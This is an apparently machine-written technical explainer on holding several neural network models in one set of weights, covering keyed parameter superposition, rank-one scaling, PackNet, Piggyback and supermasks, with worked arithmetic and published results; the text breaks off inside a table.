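# Several models in one set of neural network weights: masks, keys, rank-one scaling and switchable capabilities

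## What does it mean for one set of weights to hold several models?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Usually one set of weights gives one model, but since 2019 researchers have published a number of techniques for getting several models from one set. These techniques combine the shared weights with something else, such as a list of signs or a pattern of zeros and ones, to produce a particular model. Changing this extra part produces a different model, perhaps one that sorts different images, or one that can write Spanish when the other cannot. The techniques come from different areas of machine learning and are described in different terms, but their arithmetic is similar enough that a single description can cover them.

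### Layers, training and forgetting

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. It then applies a simple fixed function to every entry and passes the result on. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight to lay readers as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes, or "neurons". For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with W = [[2, −1], [3, 4]] (the top row is 2, −1 and the bottom row is 3, 4) and x = (1, 2). The top row gives 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and the bottom row gives 3×1 + 4×2 = 11, so y = (0, 11). Real layers do the same calculation with thousands of rows and columns.

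Training sets the weights. For each example, the training program measures how wrong the output is, computes the gradient (how much the error would change if each weight moved a little) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers of large language models first pre-train them on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune them on smaller, more specific data. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and overwrites them.

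Training the small layer on a new task can damage an old one. Suppose the old task is only to turn (1, 2) into (0, 11), which W does perfectly, and the new task is to turn (1, 1) into (3, 7). W currently turns (1, 1) into (1, 7), so the first entry is too low by 2. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of one half, adds 1 to both weights in the top row. The weights are now [[3, 0], [3, 4]], which give the correct answer for the new task but turn the old input (1, 2) into (3, 11). The resulting error of 3 is the size of the update, 1, multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs, 1×1 + 1×2. If the new input had been (2, −1), which is at right angles to the old one, the overlap would have been zero and no amount of training on the new task would have changed the old answer.

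Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trace it to the same cause: training on task B changes weights that mattered for task A. They made a series of tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed random way, with a new shuffle for each task. Under plain gradient descent, performance on the first task dropped once training moved to the second, and got worse as further tasks arrived. Tying every weight to its old value with equal force protected the old task, but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Their own remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's error,

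(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Important weights barely move and unimportant ones move freely. The result is still a single compromise set of weights that has to serve every task at once.

Forgetting still occurs in language models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million parameters (roughly, weights) on four toy tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as training moved to later ones. Mixing in practice examples that the model had generated for the earlier tasks removed the forgetting entirely. The model's capacity limits this method, though. A 6-million-parameter model already trained on 17,000 tokens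 (word fragments) per parameter had so little capacity left that it could improve its Spanish only by losing English.

Larger models in ordinary use seem to forget less than the toy cases suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Across widely used methods, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, well below what earlier work had led them to expect. They also warn that a model that gets a question newly wrong may still have the knowledge but no longer retrieve it. The same warning applies to any claim that a technique has removed a capability.

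So forgetting is a strong reason to want separate models when the network is small or has little capacity left, the tasks have little in common and the old data is no longer available. For a large language model with spare capacity, replaying old data is a strong alternative to separate models.

A second problem, separate from forgetting, is the memory and computation that ensembles need. An ensemble is a group of models, called members, whose predictions are averaged. The average tends to be better than the individual members' predictions, provided that the members make different mistakes. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained neural networks that share no weights. The term comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which tested such groups as a way of estimating how uncertain a prediction is. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and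 Ba, 2020) points out that both memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members. Four networks need four full sets of weights, and every input has to go through all four networks.

### The common form

Call the one set of parameters W the shared weights. Call each model that can be recovered from it a sub-model, and whatever picks that sub-model out a selector. Then sub-model k has the weights

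W_k = T(W, selector k),

where T is a fixed rule for combining the two. Techniques differ in their choice of T and in what they allow as a selector. Here are five choices applied to the same small layer and the same input, x = (1, 2).

| Rule | Selector | Resulting weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | [[2, −1], [3, 4]] | (0, 11) |
| Binary mask | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, 0], [0, 4]] | (2, 8) |
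| Sign key | (1, −1) | [[2, 1], [3, −4]] | (4, −5) |
| Rank-one scaling | r = (1, 2), s = (1, 0.5) | [[2, −0.5], [6, 4]] | (1, 14) |
| Low-rank addition | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] | [[2, 0], [3, 4]] | (2, 11) |
| Rearrangement | swap the entries 2 and 4 | [[4, −1], [3, 2]] | (2, 7) |

A binary mask keeps the weights where it has a one and removes those where it has a zero. Applying the mask means taking its elementwise product with the weights, written ∘, which multiplies two grids of equal shape entry by entry. A mask that makes an untrained, randomly weighted network perform a task well is called a supermask.

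A sign key flips the signs of some of the layer's inputs, which is equivalent to flipping the signs of whole columns of W. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) uses such keys to store several models as one sum and calls the method "binary superposition". The name has led some later papers to mistakenly describe these keys as binary masks, but a sign key removes no weights and keeps each one at full magnitude.

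Rank-one scaling multiplies each output by an entry of r and each input by an entry of s. This is equivalent to changing the weights from W to W ∘ (r sᵀ), where r sᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is r_i times s_j. It is called a rank-one matrix because all its rows are multiples of a single row. BatchEnsemble, the method of Wen and colleagues, gives each member of an ensemble its own r and s. (Their paper swaps the letters, using r for the inputs.) A sign key is a special case in which r is all ones and s is the list of signs.

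This kind of scaling cannot reproduce the mask in the table. To do so, r₁s₁ and r₂s₂ would both have to equal 1, so none of the four numbers could be zero, yet r₁s₂ would have to equal 0. The mask has rank two, meaning that neither of its rows is a multiple of the other, and because W has no zero entries, no other scaling would produce the same weights. A selector therefore limits which sub-models training can reach, however long it runs.

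Addition leaves W unchanged and adds a second matrix to it. In language models, that matrix is usually a low-rank adapter, the product BA of two thin trained matrices. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with such an adapter learned less and forgot more than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. That result applies to the model with the adapter attached. Subtracting BA gives back the original sub-model, which performs as well as it did before.

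Rearrangement keeps every weight's value and changes only the positions of some weights. Swapping two entries in a two-by-two layer is a simple example. The language-model version swaps whole groups of weights between layers.

The common form by itself excludes almost nothing, because the selector could be the full difference W′ − W, which recovers any model W′ from any W. The claim that W holds W′ is meaningful only when the selector is small compared with W or restricted in kind. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, a sign key has a thousand signs, and a pair of scaling vectors has two thousand numbers. A mask has as many entries as W, but each is a single bit. A different selector does not always give a different model. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's outputs and halving the next layer's inputs changes the weights of both layers but not the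 network's answers.

### Exact or approximate, given or inferred

Every row of the table is exact arithmetic, so "approximate recovery" needs some explaining. It refers to a comparison with a model that somebody stored. If W is fixed and the sub-model is by definition W ∘ M, then applying M returns precisely that sub-model, today or after a thousand other masks have come along. Parameter superposition, the 2019 method, starts from several finished or half-trained models and adds them together after transforming each with its own key. Applying key k to the sum returns

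Ŵ_k = W_k + a residue from all the other models.

The sub-model is usable as long as the residue changes its outputs only slightly. Cheung and colleagues argue that the residue stays small when the layer has many more inputs than stored models.

Sub-models that can be recovered exactly can still affect each other during training. If training for one selector changes W, every other sub-model changes too. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) never trains W, so learning a new task cannot cause forgetting. The sequential version of BatchEnsemble trains W on the first task only and then freezes it. This gives later tasks the same protection, but the shared weights they use were learned only from the first task.

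Either the user or the system must also choose the selector. Wortsman and colleagues sort methods by whether the user states which task an input belongs to, and they place both parameter superposition and BatchEnsemble among those that require this information. Their own system can infer the task by searching for the mask that gives the most confident output. An earlier agent, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained on ten Atari games, also inferred the task. It had a small set of scaling factors and offsets for each game, and a separate component that guessed from the incoming data which game was being played. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its scores only modestly.

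Inferring the selector from the input is convenient when selectors stand for tasks, but it would be a fault when they stand for permissions, because anyone could reach the restricted sub-model by asking a restricted question.

### Two things called superposition

"Superposition" has a different meaning in interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. There it concerns activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers while the network runs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of an input using only two dimensions. When the features were rarely present, the networks represented all five as directions spread out like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are only 72° apart, so they interfere. In the worked version in *Math for AI safety* (2026), reading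 off one feature while its neighbour is also active returns 1.31 instead of the true value of 1.

Elhage and colleagues cite the superposition of models as a "closely related phenomenon", and the family resemblance is real: both pack in more items than there are perpendicular directions to hold them, and both pay in interference. The differences matter more here. What parameter superposition packs together is whole models, in the weights, and a designer puts them there with keys chosen for the purpose. Features end up superposed because training happens to find that arrangement, and no one holds a list of the directions. The noise behaves differently as well. A feature disturbs its neighbours only while it is active, whereas every model in a sum of weights adds its residue to every calculation. The standing of the two claims differs too. Anyone can check that a sum of keyed weights contains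 several models, because someone built it that way; that large language models superpose their features "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). (The title *Supermasks in Superposition* adds a third usage, a weighted blend of masks.)

### Why anyone wanted this

The first use of several models in one set of weights was learning tasks in sequence. Cheung and colleagues proposed parameter superposition as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting. In their test with fifty successive pixel shuffles, a standard network averaged 61.8% on the last ten tasks by the end, against a published 97.0% for elastic weight consolidation. In 2020, BatchEnsemble used shared weights to build ensembles that need less memory and compute than separate networks. The same paper also applied the method to sequential learning by giving each task, instead of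 each ensemble member, its own pair of vectors. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the requirements are nearly opposite. Ensemble members should agree on the task and differ in their mistakes, while sub-models for separate tasks may have nothing in common.

In 2025 and 2026 researchers added a third aim, controlling who may use which capability. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download cannot control how the model is used afterwards, so the restriction has to be in the weights or in something the developer withholds. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train language models that behave one way as released and another way once an authorised user applies a secret rearrangement. They cite parameter superposition and BatchEnsemble as earlier cases of one set of parameters supporting several recoverable models.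 Controlling access also requires that people without the secret cannot extract the restricted capability. The earlier work did not need this, because a network that classifies images under fifty keys succeeds if each key works, regardless of what someone could extract without one.

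## How can trained models be summed and then read back with keys?

Parameter superposition, a method from Cheung and colleagues, scrambles each of several models with its own key, then adds them into one grid of weights. The arithmetic within a layer is simple enough that we can work out by hand how well the method should perform.

### Storing and reading back

Take K models and look at one layer. Model i has weights W_i and a key C_i, which is a matrix with an inverse. The sum to store is

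W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹.

To use model k, multiply by its key:

W C_k = W_k + Σ_{i≠k} W_i C_i⁻¹ C_k.

The key C_k cancels its own inverse, leaving W_k intact. Every other model W_i is still multiplied by C_i⁻¹C_k, and these terms together are the noise. Because (W C_k)x equals W(C_k x), the key can be applied to the layer's input without changing W. A deep network repeats this operation at every layer, with a separate key for each.

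In an example layer with four inputs and one output, model 1 is the row (3, 1, 2, 2) with the sign key (1, 1, −1, −1), and model 2 is the row (1, 2, 2, 1) with the key (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each row by its key, entry by entry, gives (3, 1, −2, −2) and (1, −2, 2, −1), which sum to (4, −1, 0, −3). A sign key is its own inverse, so model 1 is read back by multiplying the sum by the first key again, which gives (4, −1, 0, 3). This is a poor copy of model 1, since the second weight has the wrong sign and the third is zero. But on the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 6, which is closer to model 1's output of 8 than the 14 produced by adding the two models without keys. Model 2 still affects the output, but two of its four contributions now have flipped signs, so they sum to −2 instead of 6.

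### Kinds of key

Cheung and colleagues use keys that leave the length of the input unchanged. The most general is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the whole input space and may also reflect it. For a layer with M inputs, this key takes M² numbers, about as many as a separate copy of a square layer, so they call it impractical.

The keys that need less storage and computation act on each input entry separately. A complex key multiplies entry j by a complex number of length one, e^{iφ_j}, with a random angle φ_j. The network's weights must then also be complex, which doubles the size of W. A variant uses the same list of angles for all models and gives model k the k-th power of that key, so entry j turns by kφ_j and each new model needs only one new number. Restricting the angles to 0 and 180 degrees gives the sign key, which works with real weights.

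| Key | Numbers to add for one more model | With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate layer) | one per weight | 1,000,000 |
| Rotation | M² | 1,000,000 |
| Complex | M angles | 1,000 |
| Power of one complex key | the exponent k | 1 |
| Sign | M signs | 1,000, of one bit each |

### How large is the noise?

Consider one output of the layer under sign keys. Let w_i be model i's row of weights for that output and c_i its key. Reading with key k gives

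w_k·x + Σ_{i≠k} Σ_j b_ij w_ij x_j, where b_ij = c_ij c_kj.

Each b_ij is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest, so every term in the double sum averages zero and the noise has zero mean. In the square of the noise, products of two different terms also average zero. Only the squares remain:

variance = Σ_{i≠k} Σ_j w_ij² x_j².

If no handful of entries dominates, and large weights do not systematically meet large inputs, the inner sum is close to ‖w_i‖²‖x‖²/M, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For K − 1 other models of similar length,

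variance ≈ ((K − 1)/M) ‖w‖²‖x‖².

The signal, w_k·x, equals ‖w‖‖x‖η, where η is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. So

noise / signal ≈ √((K − 1)/M) / η.

In the four-input example, the variance is 10, so the typical error is about 3.2 on a signal of 8; the actual error was 2. With 50 models and η = 0.5, the noise is about 0.31 times the signal in a layer with 2,048 inputs. In a layer with 128 inputs, it is 1.24 times the signal, so the model should be close to useless.

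In this calculation, the correct factor is 1/M for sign keys, complex keys and rotations. The appendix to the 2019 paper gets 1/M for rotations, but η²/M for sign keys and η/M for complex keys. The extra powers of η come from assuming that every product w_j x_j has size about (η/M)‖w‖‖x‖, which holds only if the products all have the same sign. If the variance contained η², η would cancel out of the ratio, and how well a model's weights line up with its inputs would seem not to matter.

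If a row of weights has no particular relation to its input, η is about 1/√M and the ratio of interference to signal becomes √(K − 1). The interference from one other model would then be as large as the signal.

This is why the method relies on inputs that lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose the inputs for a task vary along only d of M directions. A row of weights lying within those directions typically has an η of about 1/√d, and the ratio becomes √((K − 1)d/M). The models fit as long as Kd stays well below M. Counting equations gives a similar limit, because a row must satisfy d equations to copy a model exactly on d directions, and it has only M numbers to do it with. If the inputs of every task filled the whole space, a single model would need all M numbers in each row. Cheung and colleagues regard the low-dimensional assumption as mild, since natural images and speech occupy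 far fewer dimensions than their number of raw pixels or samples.

### Training inside the sum

The models can be trained while they are in the sum. With sign keys, the error on task k depends only on W with the signs of some columns flipped, so the gradient for W is the gradient W_k would have received on its own, with the same columns flipped. Each training step is therefore already scrambled when it is added to the sum. Applying key k reverses the flips, and W_k moves as it would in ordinary training. Under any other key, the same step looks like a small random disturbance. Key entries of +1 and −1 leave the size of the step unchanged, whereas an entry of 2 would double the gradient when it is added to W and double the change again when the key is applied.

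Keys also shrink the overlap between old and new inputs that causes catastrophic forgetting. The network first trains on c_m ∘ x_old and later on c_k ∘ x_new. The overlap between the two is typically about ‖x_new‖‖x_old‖/√M, however similar the original inputs were. With M = 1,000 input components of similar magnitude, that is about 3% of the overlap between two identical inputs.

The noise formula describes models that are summed after training, so it does not directly apply to models trained in sequence. The fortieth model, for example, is trained with the residue of the first 39 already present, and gradient descent corrects for that residue. Only later training can degrade its answers.

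### What the experiments found

Cheung and colleagues ran their main test on the fifty pixel shuffles, with 1,000 training steps on each. The networks had two hidden layers, and every task got its own random key. At the end of training, average accuracy over the last ten tasks was 97.6% with sign keys, 97.4% with complex keys and 97.2% with powers of one key, compared with 61.8% for the standard network.

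The 97.0% figure for elastic weight consolidation comes from a graph in an earlier paper, not a new run, and a 0.6-point lead between networks trained by different people is weak evidence that one method is better. The measure is also lenient. It averages over tasks 41 to 50, which had at most nine later tasks to disturb them, so it barely tests what happens to a model after dozens of others are added.

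Accuracy on the first task is the harder test, and it improved with width, as expected from the formula. In tests with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, the narrow networks with sign keys still forgot, though less than standard networks of the same size. At 2,048 units, accuracy on the first shuffle was virtually unchanged after training on 49 others. The kind of key mattered only in narrow networks. At 256 units, rotations did best, followed by complex keys and then sign keys, while at 2,000 units sign and complex keys performed nearly equally.

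Shuffled pixels are an artificial task, so the paper also includes a test in which the labels change. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional image network, trained for 20,000 steps on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and then for 20,000 steps on each of four sets of ten classes from the related CIFAR-100. All five tasks shared one output layer, so the same output might mean a vehicle in one task and an animal in the next. A standard network lost its ability to do the first task, and a stronger baseline with a separate output layer for each task also lost much of it. The network with sign keys lost very little. This is encouraging for ordinary image networks, but the test stored only five models, not fifty.

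### What a wrong key returns

If the wrong key belongs to another stored model, it retrieves that model in working order, and the network processes the input as if it came from that model's task. If the key belongs to no stored model, every model in the sum stays scrambled and the layer outputs zero-mean noise.

Sign keys fail gradually. If a fraction p of the signs is wrong, the expected signal shrinks to (1 − 2p) of its full size. A key with a tenth of its signs wrong therefore keeps 80% of the signal, which may well be enough in a wide layer. With half the signs wrong, the expected signal is zero, and with all of them wrong, the layer returns the model multiplied by −1. Sign keys are therefore less secure than the word "key" suggests, since a partly correct key can still work, while a password with one wrong character does not.

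### How many models fit?

The 2019 paper left this open and suggested that the answer would depend on the network and the family of tasks. A year later, Wortsman and colleagues provided an outside test by using the 2019 method as a baseline for their own. They used rotation keys, the strongest and most resource-intensive kind, and added pixel shuffles until they had 250.

| Tasks learned | Hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
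|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| 150 | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| 200 | 42.7% | 69.1% |
| 250 | 36.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls gradually as more models are added, with no sharp limit, as expected if each model adds a little noise to all the others. The larger network has about seven times as many weights but holds only about 2.3 times as many tasks at the same accuracy. It falls to 64.6% at roughly 230 tasks, while the smaller network does so at 100. One likely reason is that the noise in a layer depends on its number of inputs, and the first layer takes the same 784 pixels in both networks.

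*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyzes a simpler kind of memory, in which random codes for symbols are added into one vector. It finds that capacity grows in proportion to the vector's dimension, up to about half a bit per neuron. When there are many items, retrieval accuracy depends on the dimension divided by the number of items, much as the noise here depends on M/(K − 1).

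In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) gave keys to inputs instead of models, then added several inputs together and sent the sum through one network in a single pass. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, processing two images at a time did not reduce accuracy, while processing four reduced it by between 1.24 and 3.18 percentage points. They also proved a bound on the interference for a version that handles text and other sequences. The bound improves with width and with the cosine between the vectors to be compared, and worsens with the number of inputs.

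These results mostly concern storing and reading a model once. In a deep network, each layer's noisy output becomes the next layer's input, so errors can build up. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines a related design without external keys, in which one network of width D holds T small networks of width d and only a few of them are active on any input. Its predecessor's calculation was wrong for several layers, where the errors grew too fast. In the corrected design, the largest error first appears in the second layer, and T can grow roughly as D²/d² for a fixed number of active circuits, so the small networks together cannot have more weights than the large one. The same limit should hold for keyed sums. Fifty digit classifiers fit into one network because each needs only a small part of its weights.

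The constants can also severely limit capacity. According to a comment under *Rotations in superposition*, a follow-up that tests the design with hand-coded weights, the design works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At that limit, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each small one to hold more of them than would fit side by side.

### Finding the key without being told

In nearly all of these experiments, the user says which task an input belongs to. Cheung and colleagues leave choosing the key automatically to future work, and suggest making the key differentiable so that gradient descent could search for it.

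One experiment tested keys that indicated the current task less precisely. Pictures of clothing rotated through a full circle every 1,000 training steps. Ten keys, changed every 100 steps and reused on each rotation, kept the network from forgetting the upright pictures. Changing the key at every step required 1,000 models in the sum. This still beat a standard network but did worse than ten keys, presumably because each model saw a hundredth as much data and interference was higher. Blending each key's angles with those of its neighbours improved the results. Similar keys let neighbouring models share what they learn, so a designer can accept less separation between models in exchange for more sharing when one task changes gradually into the next.

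### Summing fine-tuned models

More recent work applies keys to models already fine-tuned from one common starting point. In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) subtract the pre-trained weights from each fine-tuned model and sum only the differences. Task arithmetic, an earlier technique, adds these differences to the pre-trained weights without keys and uses the resulting model for every task. Its scaling factor has to be small enough to keep the differences from overwhelming each other. Zhou and colleagues instead scramble each difference before summing. They flip the signs of random columns, an idea they credit to the 2019 paper, and shuffle the differences between layers of the same type. A random seed is enough to regenerate both changes, so each additional model takes almost no extra memory.

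Their largest test used CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Accuracy is the average over all the tasks in the sum, and storage is in gigabytes.

| Models | Separate | Keyed sum | Plain sum | Storage, separate | Storage, keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 10.53 | 2.87 |
| 14 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 79.1% | 18.18 | 2.87 |
| 20 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 25.84 | 2.87 |

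The keyed sum scores within a point of the separate models, though the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.7 points as more models are added. On eight language tasks with Flan-T5-base, a small text model, the keyed sum and the separate models both scored 86.4%. With low-rank adapters for the same model, the keyed sum scored 84.4% and the separate adapters 84.6%, but summing saved almost no memory because the adapters were already small.

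The method works so well partly because the pre-trained weights, which provide much of the model's ability, are kept outside the sum and are not scrambled by a key. Only the differences interfere with one another, and fine-tuning usually changes weights little, so the noise is small compared with the full weights. But for 20 differences of equal length in unrelated directions, the noise is √19, or about 4.4, times as long as the difference the user wants to recover. The sum is still usable because most of that noise cancels when the model processes an actual input. The team also tried keys with normally distributed random entries instead of signs. Accuracy fell sharply, which they attributed to such keys not preserving lengths.

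A wrong key has a milder effect here than in the 2019 scheme. It returns the pre-trained model plus noise, so the pre-trained model's abilities may well remain.

Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, found a case that needs no key. They took seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pre-training, and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each model on each of eight image tasks. For each task, they added the seven adapters together and applied the same sum to every model. Average accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each model used only its own adapter and 59.85% with no adapter. The pre-trained model takes the place of a key because it responds mainly to the adapter trained on it.

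Watanabe and colleagues also tested the equivalent of a wrong key by leaving out a model's own adapter and giving it the sum of the other six. Accuracy was 59.91%, almost exactly that of the model with no adapter. The adapters' directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of about 0.001, compared with 0.42 for two adapters trained on the same model from different random starts. They acknowledge that perpendicular directions cannot be the full explanation. A single adapter trained on all seven models at once reached 89.34%, so directions that help every model exist, but separate training did not find them.

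All these models are small by current standards, and neither team reports summing large language models. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that interference too weak to notice among seven adapters may add up in a larger collection.

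## How do on/off masks select different models from the same weights?

Each model stored in a keyed sum adds noise to all the others, so the sum gets worse as more models are added. Binary masks add no such noise as long as the weights they keep stay fixed. The main designs differ in where the shared weights W come from. PackNet trains them piece by piece, Piggyback takes them from a trained network, and supermask methods draw them at random.

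### PackNet: freed weights go to the next task

Large networks often work almost as well with more than half of their weights removed. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) reuses the removed weights for further tasks. It trains a network on task 1, then prunes it by setting the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in every layer to zero. Pruning lowers accuracy, so PackNet trains the remaining weights a little longer on task 1 and then freezes them permanently. It then trains only the pruned weights on task 2, although the sub-model for task 2 also uses the frozen ones. Pruning most of the weights trained on task 2 makes room for task 3.

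After training on task 1, a row of four weights might be (3, −0.2, 0.1, 2). Pruning half of them leaves (3, 0, 0, 2). Training on task 2 changes the two zeros to 1.5 and −0.4, and pruning removes the −0.4. Training on task 3 changes the remaining zero to 0.8. The finished row is (3, 1.5, 0.8, 2), and a list of labels, (1, 2, 3, 1), records which task first used each weight. To run task 2, the program keeps the weights labelled 1 or 2 and sets the other to zero, which gives (3, 1.5, 0, 2).

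Adding a task therefore cannot change an earlier one. But the sub-models are nested, so later tasks use the weights of earlier ones. The owner can delete task 3 without affecting task 1, but deleting task 1's weights would also break tasks 2 and 3.

Mallya and Lazebnik tested the method on VGG-16, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They added three tasks: identifying bird species, car models and kinds of flower. With 75% pruning, and averaged over all six orders of adding the tasks, the error rates were 24.95% for birds, 15.75% for cars and 9.75% for flowers, compared with 22.57%, 13.97% and 8.65% for separate networks. The error on ImageNet rose from 28.42% to 30.87%, entirely because of the initial pruning. It rose to 39.23% under Learning without Forgetting, an earlier method designed to preserve the network's old responses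 while training every weight.

This method leaves fewer weights for each later task. If the first pruning frees 50% of the network's weights and each later pruning frees 75% of the weights just trained, the first added task can train 50% of the network and keeps 12.5%. The fifth added task can train about 16% and keeps 4%. The network also cannot perform several tasks in one pass, because each mask changes the values that reach the next layer.

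### Piggyback: a learned mask over a finished network

*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) keeps every weight of an ImageNet network fixed and trains only the mask. This is difficult because gradient descent works by small adjustments and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1.

Their solution gives every weight a score, which can be any real number. In the forward pass, the mask entry is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. A tiny change in a score almost never moves it across the threshold, so the true gradient for the score is zero nearly everywhere. The backward pass therefore ignores the threshold. It computes the gradient for the mask entry as if the entry could vary freely, and applies it to the score unchanged. For a layer y = (W ∘ M)x with error E, the gradient for the entry in row i and column j is

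(∂E/∂y_i) w_ij x_j.

This trick is called a straight-through estimator because the gradient passes straight through the step that has no useful gradient of its own. The formula does not contain the mask entry, so a removed weight still gets a gradient and training can restore it.

Mallya and colleagues start all scores at 0.01 with a threshold of 0.005, so every mask begins as all ones and training starts from the intact ImageNet network. Starting with equal numbers of zeros and ones worked poorly. After training, they discard the scores and keep only the mask and a new output layer with ordinary trained weights for each task.

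The Piggyback paper compares Piggyback with PackNet on five added tasks, running PackNet once with the tasks added in the table's order and once in reverse. The table gives error rates for VGG-16.

| Task | Piggyback | Separate networks | PackNet, birds first | PackNet, sketches first | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20.99% | 21.30% | 22.30% | 29.69% | 36.49% |
| Cars | 11.87% | 12.49% | 15.81% | 21.66% | 54.66% |
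| Flowers | 7.19% | 7.35% | 10.33% | 10.25% | 20.01% |
| Paintings, by artist | 29.91% | 29.84% | 32.80% | 31.48% | 49.53% |
| Sketches | 22.70% | 23.54% | 28.62% | 24.88% | 58.53% |

PackNet's error on birds is 7 points higher when it learns that task last. The order of tasks doesn't affect Piggyback, because each mask applies to the same unchanged weights. Piggyback also slightly outperforms separate networks on four of the five tasks. Mallya and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to deleting weights, which leaves less freedom to overfit a small set of images.

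The advantage disappears in deeper networks. On ResNet-50, the error on paintings was 28.67% with a mask and 24.40% with a separate network. When each task also trained the few parameters that rescale a layer's activations, the error with a mask fell to 25.92%, which suggests that deleting weights had disrupted the scale of the activations.

Most masks change little. In VGG-16, the flower mask removes 4.51% of the weights, the bird mask 14.09% and the painting mask 34.14%, with more removed from later layers. The flower and bird sub-models therefore share at least 81% of the weights. Small changes are enough because ImageNet training has already produced features that suit many kinds of picture. When the team repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 with random weights, the error rose from 5.23% to 71.17% on flowers and from 18.41% to 66.24% on birds. Both results are still far better than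 guessing among 102 kinds of flower or 200 kinds of bird.

### Supermasks over random weights

The idea that random weights might work without training came from research on pruning. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a pruned network could train well from scratch if its remaining weights were reset to their original random values. They called such a subnetwork a winning lottery ticket. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) skipped the retraining. They trained a network, made a mask that kept only the weights that ended up large, and applied it to the original random weights. The masked network recognised nearly 40% of handwritten digits, while an untrained network without a mask recognises about 10%, which is chance.

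One explanation is that masking is a kind of training. Suppose training would move one weight from 0.3 to 0.02 and another from 0.3 to 0.5. The mask sets the first to zero and leaves the second at 0.3, so each has roughly its trained value, or at least the right sign. Experiments on pruned networks support this. Fixing the pruned weights at zero gave better results than fixing them at their initial values, and the benefit came from weights that had been moving towards zero during training. Keeping only large weights whose sign had not changed raised accuracy on digits to 80%. Replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy on digits to 86% and gave 41% on CIFAR-10.

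These masks came from a trained network, so they carried some of the results of training. Zhou and colleagues, who were at Uber, also trained masks directly over random weights. They gave each weight a probability of being kept and drew a new random mask from those probabilities on every forward pass. With a correction for the number of missing weights, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on digits, against 97.7% for ordinary training, and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, against 78.3%.

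Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the sampling was holding the method back, since a large network will probably never draw the same mask twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, uses scores in a similar way to Piggyback but replaces the threshold with a ranking:

1. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
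2. Run the network and measure the error E.
3. Change every score, including those of the missing weights, by s_ij ← s_ij − β (∂E/∂y_i) w_ij x_j, where β is the step size.
4. Rank the scores again and repeat. The weights never change.

Here is one step for a single output with four inputs, x = (1, 2, 1, 1), where the mask keeps half of the weights. The target is 3, E is half the squared error, and β is 0.05.

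| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight × input | 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Kept before | yes | yes | no | no |
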